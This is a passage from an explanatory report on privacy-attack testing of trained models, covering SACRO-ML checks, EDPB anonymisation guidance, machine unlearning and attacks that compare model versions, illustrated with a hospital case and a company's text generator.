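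Other organisations rely more on paperwork. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* reports that Findata, the Finnish authority for reusing health and social data, requires applicants to complete a questionnaire about how they built the model and will use it, in which attack testing is one of many questions. However, Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, still described researchers' inability to export trained models from TREs as an obstacle to reproducing their results.

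### Checks before training and attacks afterwards

With SACRO-ML, researchers train their models as usual, but use "safe" versions of standard tools that warn them about risky settings (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022, *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*). The trusted research environment (TRE) records its limits in a file that researchers can't edit.

One such setting is the smallest number of records allowed in a leaf of a decision tree. The usual default is 1, which lets the tree create a leaf for a single patient. In a sample report, the SACRO-ML software compares this value with a recommended minimum of 5 and outputs "Do not allow release". The software also detects when a researcher changes a setting after training to make the model look safer.

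After training, SACRO-ML can simulate three attacks:

1. **A realistic membership attack.** The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, trains many extra models on similar data, typically 50 to 100. It learns how large a model's error on a record tends to be when that record was or wasn't in the training data, and then checks which pattern the real model's error fits better.
2. **A worst-case membership attack.** This attack learns from the model's outputs for the actual training and test records, with each record correctly labelled as one or the other. A real outsider would not have those labels.
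3. **A worst-case attribute attack.** The attacker has a record with one value missing and tries every possible value. If exactly one value makes the model most confident, and that confidence is above a set limit, the attacker chooses it. Otherwise the answer is "don't know". For quantities such as income, a range within 10 per cent of the true value counts as correct, which resembles the p% rule for business totals.

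The software reports the third result as an Attribute Risk Ratio. If the attack finds the correct value for 6 per cent of training records and 3 per cent of test records, the ratio is 2. Smith and colleagues count only ratios above 1 as leaks, because any useful model contains some general information.

This attack would miss the disclosure in case A because it infers a missing input, and the diagnosis is the model's output. Even if the hospital adapted the attack to the diagnosis, the ratio would not reveal a pattern that the model applies equally well to men outside the training data.

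### Table rules applied to a decision tree

SACRO-ML also has structural tests, which apply the rules for tables and regressions to a model without simulating an attack. They suit decision trees particularly well, because a tree puts each record in exactly one leaf, just as a table puts each person in one cell. For other types of model, the software groups training records that receive the same predicted probabilities.

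Suppose the hospital trains a tree that asks only one question: is the patient a man aged 40 to 44 in this postcode? One leaf holds the 12 men and the other holds the remaining 988 patients. SACRO-ML's *Source code for sacroml.attacks.structural_attack* contains five tests, which would give these results with a threshold of 10:

| Test | Calculation for this tree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom: records minus learned parameters | 1,000 − 4 = 996 | Pass |
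| Minimum count: records in the smallest group | 12 | Pass |
| Class disclosure: smallest number of people with any outcome in any group | 0 men without the diagnosis | Fail |
| Low counts: the same, ignoring zeros | 12 | Pass |
| Risky settings | The tree is only one question deep | Pass |

Only the class-disclosure test detects the problem. The minimum count misses it, as it did for the table. The test that ignores zeros also misses it, because the zero reveals the diagnosis.

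Preen and Smith define class disclosure differently. Under their definition, a model fails if it gives any record a probability below k/N for any outcome, where k is the threshold and N is the number of training records. For the hospital, the minimum is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. The next table compares the two definitions for several possible leaves.

| Leaf | Probability version (limit 1%) | Count version (limit 10) |
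|---|---|---|
| 12 men, all with the diagnosis | Fail (0%) | Fail (0) |
| 12 men, 11 with the diagnosis | Pass (8.3%) | Fail (1) |
| 48 men aged 40 to 44 in other postcodes, 2 with the diagnosis | Pass (4.2%) | Fail (2) |
| 40 men aged 35 to 49 in the postcode, 14 with the diagnosis | Pass (35%) | Pass (14) |

The second leaf passes the probability version, although an outsider could guess each man's diagnosis and be right 11 times out of 12. The version's limit also becomes weaker as the dataset grows, and would be 0.01 per cent with 100,000 records.

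The count version is too strict in other cases. It rejects the group of 48 men from other postcodes, although their diagnosis rate of 4 per cent is close to the overall rate of 3 per cent, so an outsider learns very little. Every leaf would need at least ten patients with the diagnosis, and the hospital has only 30, so no tree with more than three leaves could pass. Neither version compares a group's rate with the overall rate, as t-closeness does for released records.

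The published code also appears to contain an error that overwrites each group's counts with the next group's, so only the last group is tested for class disclosure. The hospital's tree would then fail if the men's leaf came last and pass if it came first. A TRE that relies on this test should try it on an example with a known answer.

### Can cheap checks replace full attacks?

Full attacks are slow because the tester has to train many extra models. Preen and Smith tested whether faster checks could identify risky models first.

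The study used six datasets: two sets of intensive-care records, records of liver patients in India, synthetic emergency-department records, and two public datasets called "sick" and "mammography". It trained three types of model on each: single decision trees, random forests (which combine the answers of many trees) and XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors). It tried about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings, and ran LiRA on each with ten random divisions of the data and 100 extra models.

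Settings that were risky on one dataset tended to be risky on the others. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, the average agreement between datasets was 0.64 for decision trees, 0.72 for random forests and 0.67 for XGBoost. The riskiest models had deep trees, small leaves or many trees. Under one rule, for example, a decision tree was high-risk if its settings allowed more than seven levels of questions, leaves of seven or fewer records, and splits of groups of 15 or fewer records.

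Preen and Smith derived such rules from one of the intensive-care datasets and used them to predict which settings would be among the riskiest fifth on the other five datasets.

| Model type | Average accuracy on the other datasets |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91.4% |
| Random forest | 95.2% |
| XGBoost | 94.1% |

These figures are less impressive than they look, since a rule that called every setting low-risk would be right 80 per cent of the time. For decision trees, between 23 and 32 per cent of the settings that the rules flagged were not in the riskiest fifth. But a false alarm costs little, because researchers could usually avoid the flagged settings without making their models much worse. With random forests on the "sick" dataset, avoiding them lowered the best model's AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. (An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.)

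When a model failed the structural tests, LiRA nearly always revealed some vulnerability, but many models that passed were also vulnerable. A TRE can therefore use these tests to reject a model without running an attack, but not to approve one.

The models' vulnerability depends on how it is measured. Preen and Smith checked how many training records LiRA could identify while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the others. The result was statistically significant for 451 of the 73,600 combinations, or 0.6 per cent. Chance alone could produce up to 5 per cent at the confidence level they used. But when they compared the records with LiRA's highest and lowest confidence scores, the difference was almost always significant. LiRA detected real differences between training records and others, but could seldom identify many individuals reliably.

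The study measured only membership attacks, so it doesn't show how well the class-disclosure test detects groups like the 12 men.

### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, so an organisation has much more freedom to share a model that counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed when a model counts as anonymous.

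According to the EDPB (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The fact that a model contains only parameters does not by itself make it anonymous. The assessment has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and authorities judge each model individually.

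According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, the opinion requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the training data. Under the opinion, the developer should also document who tested the model, how, and with what results. A model for internal use may need less testing than a public one.

In July 2026, the EDPB published more general draft guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the draft updates a 2014 opinion and was open for public comment until 30 October. The draft also draws on *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on who can identify the people in it.

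The draft sets out three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** nobody's record has a unique combination of values.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can link the data to other information about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about an identifiable person.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. If they fail one, the organisation has to investigate further.

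An organisation can apply the criteria to the particular people who will receive the data, or take a simpler, more cautious approach that ignores differences in what recipients know and can do. The hospital might use the first for a model that only its own doctors can query, and the second for one it publishes.

The No Inference criterion matters most for models. An inference is meaningful only if it is liable to affect the person's rights or interests and depends on the released data, not just on general knowledge or "data about the population at large". One way to check that dependence is to produce a second version of the release without the person's records and see whether the inference still works. The Census Bureau's researchers favoured this counterfactual test.

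In case B, the company would have to remove the woman's address from all 50 emails, whoever wrote them, because the draft defines a person's record as all the values known to relate to that person. A generator trained on the remaining data would contain no information about where she lives, so the original model clearly fails the criterion.

The draft gives no clear answer for case A. Without one man's record, an outsider would still see that the other 11 men all have the diagnosis and would be almost as confident that he has it too, so the comparison suggests that the inference does not depend on his data. The draft attributes such inferences to the population at large, so the hospital could argue that its model is anonymous. But a footnote defines that population as a large group about whom the organisation has extrapolated from a sample instead of collecting information individually. Eleven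 patients in one postcode, each with a medical record, do not fit that description, so the men could argue that the model is not anonymous.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* identifies other gaps in the draft, which calls for testing but does not explain how to design a test or how much its result proves. The draft also does not mention differential privacy or say whether the comparison should use a model's parameters or only its answers. That choice matters because a company can restrict or withdraw a query service but can't recall a file that people have downloaded.

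### Do simulated attacks understate or overstate the risk?

Some researchers worry that a failed attack gives false reassurance, because the attack may have been too weak. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* notes that, according to Opinion 28/2024, successful tests show resistance only to the attacks that the developer tried. Someone may invent a better attack after the model is public.

A test can also be too imprecise to detect a small leak. In one of the paper's examples, a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000. If the model trained on 1,000 people, as the hospital's did, the test will raise one false alarm on average, and two or three would not be unusual. The test could therefore miss a leak that affects several patients. The paper recommends trying each test on models with known leaks, then reporting the smallest leak it can detect.

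Others think that worst-case attacks exaggerate the danger. SACRO-ML's worst-case membership attack starts with labels showing who was in the training data, which is what a real attacker would want to find out. Ritchie and colleagues say that existing measures describe theoretical risk, with little evidence of how much it matters in practice. DARE UK searched the literature in 2022 and found no data breach caused by a trained model, but this is weak evidence of safety because DARE UK attributed it to how new the technology was, particularly for health data.

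Both criticisms are sound. A worst-case attack may succeed without showing a practical threat, and a realistic attack may fail only because it needs improvement. A tester learns more when a worst-case attack fails or a realistic one succeeds, so it makes sense to run the worst-case attack first and use a realistic one to investigate any model where the first attack succeeds.

Even a worst-case attack does not set a true upper limit on disclosure risk. SACRO-ML's membership attack uses only the model's outputs and, by default, one type of attack model. Someone who has downloaded the parameters might do better, so a TRE should be more cautious about releasing a model file than about offering a query service.

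How cautious a TRE should be also depends on what it wants to prevent. Ritchie and colleagues explain that computer scientists tend to measure how often an attacker is right. Statisticians and TRE staff also want to stop people from believing they have identified someone, even wrongly, because that belief alone can damage public trust. So an attack with many false positives is still a concern for them.

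In case A, a checker would not find the problem even with a perfect membership attack. The checker could find it by comparing the model's prediction for each group of patients with the overall rate of 3 per cent, which does not require simulating an attack.

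## Which rules of official statistics carry over to trained models?

The hospital can compare each group's predicted rate with the overall rate because its model, like a table, gives one answer for each combination of age, sex and postcode. Statistical offices also have rules for counting contributors, withholding related figures, comparing releases and controlling access. Some of these rules need only small changes to work for models, but others depend on properties of tables that text generators lack.

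### Minimum counts

A minimum count protects people in a table because a reader can't tell which of the people in a cell is the one they are looking for. In training, a higher count also makes a value easier to extract, because every record containing the value pushes the model's parameters towards it. Fifty emails containing one woman's address make the address easier to extract, and they don't hide her among other people because all fifty are about her.

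An organisation that applies a minimum count to training data should therefore count people rather than records, just as a statistical office combines the branches of one company. The woman's address then has a count of one and fails any threshold above one. If she lives with three relatives, the count is four, which still fails a threshold of ten.

Counting people is harder in text than in a survey. A statistical office knows who supplied each figure, but the company has to work out whom each email is about, since the sender may be a colleague of that person. A high number of records per person is a rough warning sign. The number is 50 for the address and 1 for the diagnosis.

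A correct count of people doesn't protect a value that everyone in a group shares. If all the men in a table row have the same diagnosis, the table reveals each man's diagnosis whether the row has 12 men or 50. A larger uniform group makes it harder to find a man's record but can raise the probability a model assigns to his diagnosis, so the hospital also needs a test for group disclosure.

### Complementary suppression

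When a statistical office withholds a figure, it also withholds others from which a reader could calculate it. A developer who removes a fact from a language model has a similar problem. *UIPE* (2025), a paper on unlearning, gives the example of a patient called John. After a developer removes the fact that he has diabetes, the model may still output that he needs regular insulin injections. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "deep unlearning" for removing a fact so that nobody can deduce it from those that remain.

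In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes. They chose 200 encyclopaedic facts that each of two language models knew, and tried to remove them with five unlearning methods. They then searched for chains of up to three related facts that the model still accepted, and had another language model rate how confidently someone could infer the removed fact from them. In most tests, measured forgetting was at least 20 per cent lower than when they checked only the removed fact. For example, one model no longer confidently confirmed that a firm of architects had created a building in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to a property company and the company to the building.

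The developer can remove the supporting facts too, but this damages the model. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested this on relationships between characters in the Harry Potter books. A model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because Arthur is the father of both, or because Molly is the mother of both. Removing one fact from each pair is enough to block both inferences. The researchers' method, a "minimum cut", finds the set of facts that breaks every known chain of inference with the least estimated damage to the model. It assumes that removing a fact does more damage when the model is more confident about it. Statistical offices solve much the same problem when they choose which extra cells to withhold.

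The table gives results for one unlearning method, negative preference optimisation combined with training on the facts the model should keep. A forgetting score of 1 means unlearning broke every chain that supports the target facts, and a score of 0 means it had no overall effect. The other columns show the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Gemma 4 31B: forgetting | Gemma 4 31B: nearby facts | Qwen3.5 27B: forgetting | Qwen3.5 27B: nearby facts |
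|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

The minimum cut is a reasonable compromise on Qwen but leaves many chains intact on Gemma, perhaps partly because the search misses some. It found 1,376 valid chains in Gemma, whereas a search of the researchers' own map of the books found 2,794. A statistical office doesn't have this difficulty within a single table, because it knows every figure it is about to publish and can calculate the range those figures imply for each missing one.

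Both studies used well-known facts with many connections, and Wang and colleagues chose those with the most supporting chains. A private address probably has fewer connections, but one may be enough to infer it. For example, an email might say that the woman lives next door to a colleague whose address the model can produce.

Related columns cause the same problem in case A. If the hospital removes the postcode, a retrained model gives each of the 12 men a 23 per cent chance of having the diagnosis. But the records might also name each patient's GP surgery, and the 12 might all attend one with only three other men their age, none of them diagnosed. The model could then give each of the 12 a chance of 12 in 15, or 80 per cent.

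### Differencing

Subtracting one table from another can isolate a single person, but regressions seemed to avoid this risk. Ritchie and colleagues class regression coefficients as safe to release partly because adding one person changes all of them, so a reader has no single figure to subtract.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that the changes can reveal the person's whole record. Let β⁺ be the coefficients of a linear regression trained with the person's data, β⁻ the coefficients after retraining without it, and x the person's characteristics. Then:

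C × (β⁺ − β⁻) = α × x

C is a matrix that describes how the characteristics vary together in the training data, and α is a single unknown number. The attacker can estimate C from public data about similar people. Most regressions include a constant term, so one entry of x is always 1, and dividing the left-hand side by its matching entry removes α. For example, if the left-hand side is (0.02, 0.84, 0.02), dividing by the first entry gives (1, 42, 1). That could be a person aged 42 who has the yes-or-no characteristic in the third position.

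On income data from the American Community Survey, this attack reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly. A membership attack on a single version of the same kind of model did little better than guessing. The researchers retrained each model from scratch, so a flaw in the unlearning can't explain the leak.

The attack needs both sets of coefficients, with only one person's data changed between them. Deleting one record from thousands changes the coefficients very little, so rounding them before publication would probably hide much of that change. The rule that regressions are safe may therefore still be sensible for a table of coefficients in a journal article, but it does not hold for a model that an organisation updates after every deletion request.

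Some attacks need only query access. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the first study of the problem, gave the attacker the model's confidence scores from before and after a deletion. The attacker uses other models to learn how deleting a record changes the scores, then submits the target's record to both versions and compares the results. Against a decision tree trained on income data, this attack had an AUC of 0.882, while an ordinary membership attack had an AUC of 0.497, no better than chance. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) found that queries could reveal a deleted record completely if the model was a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such a model copies its answer from the most similar training record, so a deletion changes its answers only near the deleted record.

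Differencing could also undo the protection given by the hospital's wider age band, in which 14 of 40 men, or 35 per cent, have the diagnosis. If a man with the diagnosis has his record deleted, the predicted rate falls to 13 in 39, or 33.3 per cent. If a man without it does, the rate rises to 14 in 39, or 35.9 per cent. An outsider who knows whose record was deleted, and sees the exact probability before and after, can tell whether that man has the diagnosis.

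Language models leak in the same way. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, had the attacker score each possible next word by combining its probabilities under the old and new versions:

log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new)

The weight w controls how strongly the attack favours words that have become less likely. Suppose the old version gives "York" a probability of 40 per cent and "Leeds" 30 per cent, and retraining leaves "York" at 40 per cent but lowers "Leeds" to 5 per cent. The old version alone would produce "York". With w at 2, the score q is p_old² / p_new, which is 0.4 for "York" and 1.8 for "Leeds", so the attack outputs "Leeds".

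The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest of a deleted passage exactly. For the news articles, the attacker knew the first half. For the patient notes, which another AI model had invented, the attacker started from details such as a name and date of birth.

| Deleted text | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
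| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Patient notes | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Comparing versions doubled the leak in the first row but added little in the second, because the old Llama model already revealed so much. Case B resembles the second row, since someone who saved the old text generator can ask it where the woman lives. Comparing versions would be more useful to an outsider who has a list of employees and wants to know whose address the company removed.

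### Deletions that expose other people

In all these examples, the person at risk is the one who asked for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deletion can also expose people who stay. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and an office publishes the median, 40. If the highest earner withdraws and the office publishes the lower of the two middle values as the new median, it publishes 30, which is someone else's salary.

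A median reveals one person's value even without deletions, so the researchers construct a less obvious case. An office publishes how many values occur exactly 2, 5, 8 or 11 times, and so on in steps of three. For every possible value, the attacker controls a multiple of three records. The attacker deletes two of these records for one value. The published number then rises by one if another person has that value, and stays the same if nobody does. Deleting a third record leaves the attacker with a multiple of three again, so they can move on to the next value.

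An office could publish this number once with differential privacy and little error. The privacy risk comes from having to publish it again after each deletion. For a modified version of the task, Cohen and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset, however the office implements retraining. Nobody is likely to publish such a statistic, and they accept that many existing unlearning algorithms may be safe. But their result shows that matching a retrained model doesn't guarantee the remaining people's privacy.

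Evidence from ordinary models is milder. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual-View Inference Attack* that unlearning changes an image classifier's confidence less for images still in its training data than for images it has never seen. An attacker with access to the model before and after unlearning can use this difference to identify which images remain. But when Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar attack on the remaining records of one dataset, its AUC stayed below 0.6.

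### Proving that a deletion happened

A person who asks for deletion may want evidence of it, but that evidence can leak information. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the company compare the probabilities that the old and new versions of the model assign to the deleted text. A large drop for that text, and none for other text, would show that the deletion worked. But if the new version responds oddly to questions about the deleted text, outsiders can also tell that something was deleted.

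None of the eleven unlearning methods tested on invented author biographies passed all four checks, which covered evidence of deletion, resistance to leaks, forgetting and retained ability. Three failed only on retained ability, and one failed only on resistance to leaks.

Their remedy uses the original model to draft each answer and discards drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. This brought both evidence and leakage to the level of a retrained model. But the company must keep running the original model, which still contains the woman's address. The method is therefore closer to an output filter than to deletion, and would not protect the address if someone obtained the model files.

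Researchers disagree about how often outsiders have both the old and updated versions of a model. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that compliance rules usually require a company to take the old model offline as soon as it has an updated one, and so studies attackers who have only the new version. That assumption is fair for many query services, but an outsider may have saved the old model's answers. Wu and colleagues note that users of downloadable models often keep earlier versions for their own fine-tuning.

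### Successive releases

A company that handles deletion requests one at a time produces a series of models, each differing from the last by one person. Grouping the requests makes the attack less effective. For a logistic regression, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when the company deleted 0.2 per cent of the records together. The AUC also fell when the attacker missed some of the versions in between. The company can't rely on this, because an attacker may save every version, so it should release fewer versions.

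An outsider can also combine different models, as with different tables. Suppose the hospital releases one model that gives men aged 35 to 49 a 35 per cent chance of having the diagnosis, and another that leaves out the men aged 40 to 44 and gives the rest a 7.1 per cent chance. An outsider who knows from a census that the groups contain 40 and 28 men can convert these rates to counts of 14 and 2, then subtract to find that all 12 men aged 40 to 44 have the diagnosis.

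Statistical offices can protect a series of tables by giving a cell the same random change each time it appears. Retraining has no obvious equivalent, because one deletion can alter every parameter. In 2023, Ritchie and colleagues found no literature on how repeated retraining should affect statistical controls. The attacks described above show why this question matters, but they don't give checkers a rule for deciding whether a new version is safe to release after the previous one.

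Differential privacy does provide a rule, since the epsilons of successive releases add up. If the hospital retrains every month with an epsilon of 1, a patient whose record stays in the data for a year has a total epsilon of up to 12. Keeping the total at 1 would require far more noise in each version. Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that some tasks that are easy to perform privately a single time require much larger errors when the data keep changing.

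### Query limits, secure access and open weights

Statistical offices offer several levels of access, from public tables to secure laboratories. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe online databases that reject a query if, together with earlier ones, it would isolate too few records. Keeping track of earlier queries takes a lot of computation, and several users can pool their answers. Researchers have also shown how to build "trackers", sequences of permitted queries that together reveal the values of a few people or even one.

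Such a system has to identify which records each query covers. The hospital can do this for its model because "male, 42" and a postcode define a group. It can then refuse to answer for groups that fail its tests. A question to a text generator doesn't select records, so the company can't calculate how many people an answer depends on. It can still count a user's questions or block answers containing the woman's address.

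Limiting the detail of each answer carries over better. In experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, showing only the highest confidence score barely weakened the attack, and its AUC was still about 0.95 against one logistic regression. Showing only the predicted category reduced the AUC to at most 0.55. They caution that other researchers have partly recovered hidden scores by repeatedly requesting the category for slightly altered inputs.

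Secure access carries over best, because it doesn't depend on what the model contains. Releasing open weights is the opposite approach, and is much like publishing a table, since the publisher can't recall either. But a table contains only the figures the office chose to print. Someone who downloads a model can query it without limit, fine-tune it to recover suppressed details, and compare it with every later version.

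### A generative model has no list of cells

A statistical office can check every cell of a table before publishing it. The hospital can do nearly the same by running its model on every possible input. With 100 ages, two sexes and 50 postcodes, there are 10,000 inputs, which a computer can run in seconds.

The company can't do this with its text generator. If the model uses 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible prompts of 50 tokens. Restricting the search to simple facts doesn't solve the problem. Wei and colleagues note that a language model has no explicit catalogue of the people, places and relationships it knows about, so they took theirs from a public database. Its 123,182 entries and 37 types of relationship can form about 560 billion statements, and the researchers could check only those near each target. A database of that kind also won't list a private individual's address.

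Statistical offices usually protect the data first and then measure the remaining risk, which is reliable when the checker can examine everything in the release. With a text generator, the checker has to search for leaks by prompting, and if a thousand prompts fail to reveal a person's address, the next one still might. Differential privacy doesn't depend on this search because it limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, including outputs nobody thought to test.

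### The two cases side by side

The table compares one realistic use of each approach. For disclosure control, the hospital widens the age band and the company removes the address before training. For differential privacy, the hospital uses an epsilon of 1 per patient and the company 0.1 per email, both with a delta of zero. For feature unlearning, each organisation makes the same changes as under disclosure control, but to a model it has already trained.

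| Case and approach | What must the organisation know beforehand? | What is guaranteed? | What is lost? | What can still leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: disclosure control | What outsiders know, and which value is sensitive | No prediction exceeds the hospital's limit | The cluster | A 35% chance, against 3% overall; more if releases combine |
| A: differential privacy | Which records belong to each patient | One man's record changes the odds by a factor of at most 2.7 | Accuracy, mostly for small groups | The pattern in the other 11 records |
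| A: feature unlearning | The pattern and the records behind it | Closeness to retraining, for some simple models | The cluster, and some accuracy | Whatever a retrained model reveals; differences from the old version |
| B: disclosure control | The address and every copy of it | The copies found are not in the training data | Very little | Missed copies and related facts |
| B: differential privacy | How many emails contain any one person's details | Odds on the address rise by a factor of at most 148 | Accuracy on all subjects | The address, to someone who has nearly found it already |
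| B: feature unlearning | The address and every copy of it | Nothing, for a neural network | Little at first, more with stronger removal | The suppressed address, related facts and differences from the old version |

In case A, disclosure control can guarantee that no prediction exceeds a set maximum, because the hospital can test every input. That guarantee covers only one model, and an outsider may learn more by combining the model with other releases. Differential privacy doesn't require the hospital to decide which column is sensitive, but its guarantee covers each man's own record, and the other 11 records still show the pattern. Domingo-Ferrer warns that a meaningful epsilon can reduce a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Unlearning offers the hospital little that retraining doesn't. Its certificate applies to models such as logistic regression, and only if the hospital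 added noise during the original training.

For the woman in case B, removing the address before training takes little effort and works if the company finds every copy. The updates that Warnecke and colleagues propose also require finding every copy, and even after unlearning, traces of the address may remain in the parameters and someone may have kept the old model.

Differential privacy is the only one of the three that protects an address the company doesn't know is in its data. But the company has to estimate how often one person's details recur before it can say how strong that protection is. The limit is a factor of 148 if the address appears in 50 emails, but about 22,000 if it appears in 100.
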